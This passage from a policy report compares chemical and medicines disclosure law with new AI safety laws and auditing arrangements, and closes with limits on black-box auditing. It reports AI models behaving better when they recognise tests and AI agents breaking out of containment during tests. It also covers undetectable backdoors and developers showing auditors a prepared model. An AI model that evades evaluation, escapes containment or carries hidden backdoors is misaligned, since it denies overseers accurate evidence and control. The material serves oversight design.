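The three problems needed different remedies, and more access to the files would not have solved them all. Regulators could read about Huahai's process but did not understand its danger, so they needed a better grasp of chemistry and more people asking difficult questions. TÜV needed to arrive unannounced, cut open some implants and check the quantities of gel. At Ranbaxy, the FDA needed the original laboratory records and someone willing to explain how the company had produced its figures.

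The cases also involve failures in different links between a test and a safety claim. Huahai's routine tests were not valid evidence that its valsartan was free of dangerous impurities, because they were not designed to find NDMA. PIP sold a product that differed from the one TÜV had approved. Ranbaxy did not run its tests as stated.

An AI regulator could face all three problems. Its staff might read an accurate description of a training method without realising that it teaches a model to hide dangerous behaviour. A developer might give an auditor a carefully prepared version of a model while customers use another, or rerun a test until it got a good score, then report the last run as the only one. A regulator could guard against hidden reruns by requiring the developer to log every run as it happens and comparing the logs with records of computer use, just as an inspector can compare implants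 with purchases of gel. Logging would not help with a training method whose danger nobody understands.

A regulator cannot use these cases to estimate how often confidential review works. They became famous because something went wrong and somebody found out. When a reviewer spots a dangerous impurity and the supplier fixes it before the drug goes on sale, the public seldom hears about it, and nobody hears about failures that remain undiscovered. FDA's counts of adequate files include any files whose dangers the reviewers missed.

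To estimate a failure rate, regulators would have to run independent tests on a random sample of products that had passed review. Europe's nitrosamine review came closer to this than any of the three investigations, because it covered medicines that nobody yet suspected. But it was limited to one family of chemicals, and companies assessed their own products.

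## How chemical and medicines law limits claims of secrecy

Publishing more of what regulators read would let outsiders catch more of the regulators' mistakes. American chemical law and European medicines law both limit what a company can ask officials to keep secret. A company can usually keep its recipe from the public, but it often cannot hide evidence that its product is harmful. Officials can read both, so these rules mainly determine what the public can see.

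### How a company claims secrecy for a chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. A company that plans to make a new chemical must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company may ask EPA not to publish some of what it submits, known as confidential business information, such as the chemical's exact name or manufacturing process.

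Section 14 of TSCA requires a company to claim secrecy when it submits the information. The company must state that it has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have good reason to think that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that these statements are true.

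For most secrecy claims, the company must also give EPA supporting reasons. It does not have to give reasons for some types of information, including details of the manufacturing process, the names of suppliers and customers, sales information and the exact make-up of a mixture. Protection for these has no fixed end date.

A company that wants to hide a chemical's identity must supply a generic name for public use that describes the structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret. It might call tribromophenyl acrylate a "halogenated aromatic acrylate", which hides the fact that the halogen is bromine. If EPA accepts the secrecy claim, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and attaches it to the public information about that chemical. Readers can then tell that two studies concern the same chemical without learning which one it is.

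EPA has 90 days to decide on a secrecy claim. It must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on sale, but only a sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need substantiation. If EPA misses the deadline, the claim stands. If it rejects a claim, it must explain why and normally wait 30 days before publishing the information, which gives the company time to go to court.

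Since a 2016 reform, secrecy claims that need substantiation last ten years. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) describes the renewal process. A company that wants another ten years must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires, and EPA must review every application. Companies can renew any number of times if they show a continuing need. Protection lapses if the company does not apply, but if EPA is late with its notice or review, the information stays secret until EPA completes that step.

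The first secrecy claims reached their expiry date on 22 June 2026. EPA had published a list of them in April so that companies could check whether theirs were on it. *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that EPA expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, confirms that claims had begun to expire. It is too early to tell how many companies will let their claims expire and how many will renew them.

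### Health studies and the people who may see more

Section 14 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act does not protect health and safety studies from disclosure if the chemical is on sale, or if the law requires testing or advance notice for it. EPA may publish such a study even if the company objects, but it must leave out anything that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

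Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether a chemical's name counts as part of a study. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, accused EPA of illegally letting companies hide chemical names in "substantial risk" reports, which they must file when they learn that a chemical may be dangerous. Duvall (2018), in *CBI in TSCA Health and Safety Studies*, argued for industry that Congress meant to protect secret names while still giving the public what it needs to evaluate the studies. A toxicologist can learn something from a study of an unnamed chemical, but a worker who reads that the chemical damages the liver cannot tell whether they are working with it.

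Some parties can see confidential information without it becoming public. States can obtain it to enforce their own laws if they agree to protect it. A doctor or nurse treating someone who may have been exposed can obtain it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, they can get the information first and complete these documents later. EPA must also disclose information when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, regardless of the cost to the company.

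Under the US *Trade Secrets Act* (18 USC 1905), a federal employee who discloses commercial secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. TSCA replaces this with its own offence for the information EPA collects under it. The maximum prison term is the same, but TSCA's offence also covers others who obtain the information under section 14, such as contractors and state officials. It exempts medical staff who give patients information needed for their treatment.

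### How many claims fail

Before the 2016 reform, companies routinely claimed secrecy and EPA seldom objected. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year and told GAO that it lacked the staff to challenge more. Companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims, which suggests that many others would have failed if challenged. But EPA chose claims that looked both doubtful and important, so the withdrawals do not show that most claims were false.

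The secrecy kept useful information from states. In an earlier study with EPA and chemical companies, Illinois officials used confidential TSCA data to identify highly toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans. They also found companies that had reported information to EPA but apparently not to the state, even though state rules required it. Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept sharing confidential information with states that protected it. They were also willing, in principle, to renew their confidentiality claims after five years or more.

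EPA now rejects many more claims. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* gives the results for cases received up to June 2019: EPA had approved every claim it reviewed in 523 cases and denied every one in just five. The latest counts, in EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, cover cases received up to 1 April 2025:

| EPA's decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
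|---|---|---|
| Approved all the claims it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied all of them | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

In 2021, EPA changed how it counts cases, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift. The totals also do not separate companies that had no real secret from those that filled in the form badly. In another 573 cases, companies withdrew their claims.

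EPA also has a backlog. It lists 17,364 cases as under review, but its other figures contradict this and imply that about 7,520 of the 25,027 cases are unresolved. The lower figure is slightly more than the 7,121 that EPA reported six months earlier. Companies benefit from the delay because their claims stay in force when a decision is late.

Disclosure rules need to be combined with a duty to test, because even a strict rule against hiding health studies has no effect if nobody has done a study. By 2005, EPA had required testing for only 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory, partly because it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people might have substantial exposure to it. Disclosure rules also give companies a reason not to test, since they would have to publish any bad results.

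### When disclosure takes a company's property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The pesticide maker Monsanto argued that EPA would be taking its property if it published the company's safety data or used the data to assess a rival's product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether EPA had to pay for disclosing Monsanto's depended mainly on the law in force when the company submitted them. Before October 1972, pesticide law did not guarantee that safety data would stay secret, so Monsanto had no right to expect it. From then until the end of September 1978, the law explicitly protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, if EPA agreed that they were, so disclosing those data could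 be a taking. After that, a new law openly allowed EPA to publish safety data, and a company that chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its pesticide could not claim a taking.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. She argued that companies had good reason to expect secrecy then, because the Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for officials to disclose such data without authority. The majority replied that a ban on unauthorised leaks does not guarantee that Congress will never authorise disclosure.

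In a footnote, the Court distinguished two ways a company can lose money from disclosure. If a rival uses the data to improve its own product, the company loses the advantage that made the secret valuable, and the government may have to compensate it. If customers stop buying a pesticide because the data reveals harmful side effects, the government owes the company nothing, because it has lost sales rather than a trade secret.

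The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much the public should see, although the lower court had thought EPA's decision to approve a pesticide gave the public all the reassurance it needed. The Supreme Court also refused to block disclosure in advance, because a company whose property had been taken could claim compensation afterwards.

The ruling gives AI regulators a reason to settle disclosure rules before developers hand anything over, because a government that promises secrecy and later withdraws that promise may owe substantial compensation. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a developer that needs no licence to release a model, because the Court's reasoning relied on a bargain in which Monsanto received permission to sell.

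### What counts as confidential

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in a case about how much individual grocery shops received from purchases made with food benefits. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

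Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He worried that, without this condition, a business and an agency could keep information from the public simply because both preferred secrecy.

An AI developer could easily meet the majority's test by keeping its safety results private and giving them to an agency that promised not to publish them. TSCA is stricter because Congress wrote a competitive harm requirement into the statute and excluded most health studies from protection. Lawmakers who want the public to see AI test results would need to write similar rules, because the general law on federal records will not make those results public.

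European law presumes openness. In 2015 EMA decided to release reports that two companies had submitted when they sought permission to sell their drugs. RAPS's *EU Court of Justice rules in favor of EMA* describes a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics and five toxicology reports from MSD Animal Health, which makes veterinary medicines. EMA had removed some passages, but the companies wanted the full reports kept secret.

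An Advocate General, a senior adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, supported a general presumption that such reports are confidential. The Court did not follow that advice, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020), a note by a Danish law firm. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an agency may rely on such a presumption but is not required to, and can instead examine each document, as EMA did.

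A company that objects to disclosure must identify the specific passages and explain how releasing them would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A vague warning that rivals might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not given EMA these details before the agency decided, and the Court refused to consider evidence that PTC produced later. EMA welcomed the judgments as confirmation that openness is the rule and that exceptions must be narrow.

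The European approach makes it harder to hide a bad result inside a long confidential report. But an agency official has to read each passage and decide whether the company's explanation is convincing. For an AI report, that official would need to understand both the science and what a competitor could learn from it.

### Sharing evidence without handing it over

The European Union's main chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import a substance in quantity to register it with safety data. Companies registering the same substance are supposed to share studies, which saves money and spares animals from repeated tests. But they are often competitors, and the company that paid for a study may not want to give the others a copy.

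A company that owns a study can sell other companies a letter of access, which lets them rely on the study in their registrations, usually without receiving the full report. The arrangement resembles a drug supplier's letter of authorization, except that the confidential document is typically a safety study rather than a description of a manufacturing process. The regulator can ask to see the study, but the buyer has to trust that it is sound.

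Companies often argue about the price. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advises that there is no single standard method for sharing costs fairly, because substances differ in the studies they need and in how many companies will share the cost. In its *Templates for negotiations on data sharing and joint submission* (2017), ECHA acknowledges that the process is especially burdensome for small companies with little regulatory experience. Its *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) includes a section on disputes and on legal remedies against the agency's decisions.

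Competitors may also need to compare information that they cannot safely show each other, such as the impurities in their products or the amounts they sell. Each can give its information to a neutral trustee, who works for the group but does not compete with its members. The trustee might report only that all the samples are the same substance, or give a total without revealing any company's share. The companies have to trust the trustee to keep their secrets and do the work properly. If one company supplies a false figure, the trustee may unknowingly report a false total.

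GAO compared REACH with TSCA and found that REACH required greater public disclosure of basic chemical properties, such as melting and boiling points, and placed tighter limits on what companies could claim as confidential.

In the U.S. Code, *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes the methods and results of tests on registered pesticides available to the public, along with information about the pesticides' effects on people and wildlife. But a competitor cannot simply use these studies to register its own product.

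Under the 1978 rules at issue in the Monsanto case, a company that produced data on a new active ingredient had ten years of exclusive use. For other data, rivals had to offer to pay if they used it within 15 years of its submission. If the companies could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration. EPA did not have to delay the rival's registration during the dispute, and a data owner that refused to take part lost its right to payment. EPA also could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, since they might use it in countries where American payment rules did not apply.

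AI regulators could borrow parts of these arrangements. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model could pay to rely on that developer's confidential safety tests, which the regulator would read in full. The tests would cover only the underlying model, so the chatbot company would still have to test its own changes. A trustee could collect reports of dangerous failures from several developers and warn them all about a shared weakness without naming the developer that reported it.

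### Does the distinction work for AI?

A model's weights, training data and training methods are much like a chemical recipe. They could help a competitor copy the product, and the public rarely needs them to understand the danger. A safety test result is more like a toxicity study. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, its developer may lose customers, just as a pesticide maker may when customers learn about side effects. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, that loss alone would not entitle the developer to compensation.

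Safety evidence is harder to separate from trade secrets when a result reveals a method. Suppose a developer reports that its model's success on dangerous biology questions fell from 40% to 5% after it removed certain papers from the training data. The 5% figure is evidence about safety, but rivals can learn what worked from the explanation. A regulator could publish the figure and withhold the explanation, much as the EPA can publish a toxicity study without the manufacturing details. Readers would then find it harder to judge whether the model lacked the knowledge or had only learned to refuse. Sometimes rivals can work out the secret from the measurements themselves, such as next-word probabilities.

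Publishing a toxicity study helps people avoid harm, but publishing the prompts that defeated a biology filter would show attackers how to get past it. Those prompts may have no commercial value, so a test based on competitive harm would leave out the best reason to keep them secret. The regulator could publish how often the filter failed and how serious the failures were, give the prompts to the developer, and reconsider publication once the developer had fixed the problem. California's AI law already lets developers redact public documents to protect safety and security as well as trade secrets.

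Publishing test methods is also riskier for AI than for chemicals or medicines, because developers can train models on the test questions. The regulator could instead publish a description of the test and a few harmless examples.

Applying TSCA's rule on banned chemicals to model weights would be a mistake. When EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that confidential information about the chemical should lose protection unless the company shows otherwise. The public then has a strong interest in the details, and the company has less business to protect. But the more dangerous a model is, the stronger the case for keeping its weights secret, even if its developer has gone out of business.

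| Material | Closest chemical equivalent | A workable rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training methods | Formula and manufacturing process | Keep secret from the public, even after a ban |
| Overall test result | Result of a toxicity study | Publish, with a clear statement of which model was tested |
| Test questions and full answers | Study methods and raw data | Let the regulator read them; publish harmless examples |
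| Prompts that defeat safeguards | No close equivalent | Give to the regulator and developer; delay or withhold publication |

The dispute over hidden chemical names closely resembles a problem in AI, where a product name does not show which version of a model was tested. Following the example of EPA's unique identifiers, a developer could partly solve this by giving each version a permanent label and attaching it to every published result. A regulator would still need a way to check that the label belonged to the model in use.

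Ten years would also be too long to keep most AI test results secret. Many models go out of use within a year or two, so the public would learn about a danger long after it had stopped mattering. Weights may need protection for much longer, because an old model can still help an attacker. A regulator could set separate expiry dates for test results and weights. It could also make developers justify every redaction when they submit a report, while the people who ran the tests can still answer questions.

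## What AI laws let regulators demand and companies withhold

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that make the largest AI developers write down how they manage catastrophic risks. Only the EU's law expressly gives a public authority the right to test a model. State officials mostly receive documents that the developer wrote, in some cases only the version it redacted for the public. The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises.

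### The European Union can ask to test a model

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

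Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may run the tests itself or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider.

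To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access under Article 92 through an API or other technical means, including source code. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model and does not contain the weights. The article's wording looks broad enough to let an expert inspect weights on the developer's premises, but it does not mention weights, so a provider could dispute that reading.

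The Act has no trade-secret exemption from these requests, but Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep trade secrets confidential. Officials may request only what they strictly need, and must protect it against theft and delete it when they no longer need it. FDA reviewers have a similar duty of confidentiality.

A provider that refuses access, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

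The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail on outside evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. After release, they promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

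Signatories also send the AI Office their risk report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The Commission can still use its powers under the Act against companies that have not signed, but they have not made the Code's promises about evaluators.

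Investigations of two American companies may soon test how far the Act reaches. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was already asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

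Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. There are good arguments against this reading. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real systems. The companies can reply that this phrase covers only planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes. But the Act tells providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The argument for exemption is even weaker for any model that was already on sale when its developer tested it.

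The dispute matters for verification because many safety claims concern what happens inside a company. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could test a released model but might have no power to ask how the developer contained it before release.

### California and New York rely on what companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a framework that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and responds to them. The framework must also cover the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require the company to hire any.

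With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law gives the office no procedure for requesting the full assessment behind a summary, visiting the company or testing the model.

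A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, whereas EPA must review at least a sample of the secrecy claims that chemical companies have to justify. California's attorney general could seek the originals in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions hid a problem.

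California also exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from its public records law. The legislature justified this by saying that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. It did not mention companies' commercial interests, and this reason does not explain why the office itself should receive only summaries.

New York at first went further. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit. It also required developers to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on California's law. The New York State Senate's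 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The new version of New York's law drops the audit and the duty to show officials unredacted protocols. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the remaining requirements, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers may redact on much the same grounds as in California and must keep the originals for five years. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The largest developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and help fund it.

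That office can write rules to implement the law, a broad power that California's agency lacks. It might use this power to require more informative summaries. It would have more trouble restoring the audit, since developers could argue that the legislature had deliberately removed it.

### Illinois lets an auditor read what the state may not

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require them to hire an auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

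The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland, and the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year.

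The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect against leaks but can make the audit worse. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors normally keep records so that others can check their conclusions. An auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

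The auditor then states in a report whether the developer has substantially complied, identifies any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes what the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the Act entitles them only to a copy "with redactions".

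In Illinois, a private auditor reads the company's secrets, and officials receive essentially the same report as the public. By contrast, officials can read drug master files in full. The Illinois Act gives officials no routine way to get an unredacted audit report, but it does exempt such reports from public records requests if officials come to possess them. Its drafters evidently thought this could happen, perhaps during a lawsuit.

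The audit checks only whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and the developer writes the framework. A company that sets a very high threshold for dangerous biological capability could pass if it runs the tests it promised and reports them accurately, even if most biologists thought the threshold reckless.

The Act does not mention testing the model. An auditor might argue that running a few tests was "reasonably necessary" to check whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer could answer that the Act grants access to "materials" and that the developer's own test records are enough.

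Officials can also learn from employees what a document leaves out. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Neither state can plan its oversight around such reports, because they depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to speak, as Dinesh Thakur did at Ranbaxy.

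Other states are still deciding who should be allowed to audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws passed in 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene groups to draw up standards. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing that could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, so its optimism about what they will achieve deserves some caution.

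### The White House Accord and its missing definitions

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

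The board committee receives the auditor's reports, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards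 for the auditors to apply, and they set no date for the auditors to finish.

The Accord also does not define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a demanding outsider or a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord's terms clearly show the gap. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), openly states the same commercial interest, saying that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

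Congress could replace these promises with law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

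If a government had to prove imminent danger in court before blocking a model, the right to test the model would be especially important. The government would need strong evidence about the model, and the developer would hold most of it.

### Reading documents and testing models

| Law or agreement | What officials can obtain | Right to test the model | Who checks | What companies may withhold | Largest fine |
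|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and any other information needed to judge compliance | Yes, through an API or other technical means | The Commission or independent experts it appoints | No trade-secret exemption for requests by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Published documents, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | None stated | No outside check required | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | $1 million per violation |
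| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None stated | No outside check required | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | None stated | An auditor chosen and paid by the developer | The same kinds of material, including in the state's copy of the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
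| White House Accord | No legal right to anything | None | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | No common rule | None |

A right to documents is enough to check some claims about a company's conduct, such as that it monitored its models in internal use. In Illinois, an auditor could check this claim against the logs if the developer agrees that the logs are necessary for the audit.

An auditor can check a company's published summary of what a model can do against the test records. But the auditor would be much more likely to catch a faulty test, such as one run with a filter left on, by repeating the test than by reading the records.

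The EU can demand documents and test models, but experts working through an API would still need to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public uses.

The EU's maximum fine is also much larger relative to revenue. In the three states, a first fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, which has revenue just above $500 million. The EU's maximum is at least 3% for a company of any size. A very large developer might reasonably prefer paying the American fine to revealing an embarrassing result, although it would also have to weigh the damage to its reputation.

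### Who gains from secrecy

The state laws let developers redact documents to guard against theft, misuse and copying by competitors. These are good reasons to keep material from the public, but weaker ones to keep it from officials.

California and Illinois already require their agencies to show reports on internal use only to staff with a "specific need to know". Illinois could have applied the same rule to full audit reports. If the legislature feared that the agency's computers were insecure, it could have had officials read the reports at the developer's office, under the same restrictions that developers may impose on auditors.

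Companies benefit from the current rules because they make the first, and often the only, decision about what to withhold. They have also helped shape those rules. Illinois legislators amended their bill after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could audit and what an audit should include, added protections for proprietary information and delayed the law by a year. Some of these changes probably improved the audits, so the companies' involvement alone does not prove that they weakened the law.

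Secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to defend. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework for government review of powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with "broad stakeholder input". The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it.

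*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the text. They argued that secrecy entrenched the largest companies, which could prepare for a review that their rivals knew little about.

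The unequal access is an advantage, though nobody has measured how large it is. The state laws partly offset it, because they impose their most expensive duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. The White House could remove the advantage by publishing the review procedure and standards, while still keeping the test questions secret.

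## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A regulator with the right to test a model still has to decide how much of it an auditor must see. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. There are mathematical limits on what an auditor can establish from a model's answers alone. Researchers have also run experiments in which auditors look for a flaw planted in a model.

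### What a clean run of answers establishes

Suppose an auditor with black-box access tests a model on n prompts drawn at random from real user requests, and the model gives no dangerous answers. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

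After 3,000 clean prompts, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 dangerous answers on a service that handles 10 million requests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the auditor would need 3 million clean prompts to reduce this upper bound to 1 in a million, and would have to grade every answer correctly.

The prompts must also be independent. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each 100 times, the auditor may learn little more from the 3,000 answers than from the first 30. Even if none of those 30 answers is a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10.

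The 3/n bound does not cover users who choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who wants help with a weapon can reword a request until the model answers, then reuse and share the wording. That wording might turn up once in a billion ordinary requests, so random sampling would almost never find it, yet it could work every time for people who know it. Auditors therefore also search for failures (red-teaming). The 3/n rule does not apply to such a search, so if a skilled team finds nothing in two weeks, nobody can calculate from this what a better team would find in two months.

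The bound also fails if test prompts differ from real requests in a way that affects the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that misbehave in situations that are rare in tests but common after release. Suppose such a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts and 1 in 100 real requests. An auditor who sends 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it, and would then put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The model would fail 100,000 times in 10 million real requests.

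If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, sending more prompts of the same kind does not help. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that, in this case, seeing no failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. This matters in practice because Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked some of its choices to the model treating the situation as a test.

### Flaws that no questioning can find

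Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an auditor cannot always expose a model's flaws by querying it, even with many well-chosen queries. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application on which the tampered classifier and an honestly trained one would disagree.

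The theorem assumes that the company is malicious, that the bank can only query the classifier, and that the bank lacks the computing power to break a standard kind of cryptography. It does not apply to accidental flaws, which nobody has deliberately hidden. It concerns classifiers rather than chatbots, although the filters around a chatbot are also classifiers.

Even an auditor who has both the weights and the training data may be unable to find a hidden flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, but left open whether it is also true of other popular training methods.

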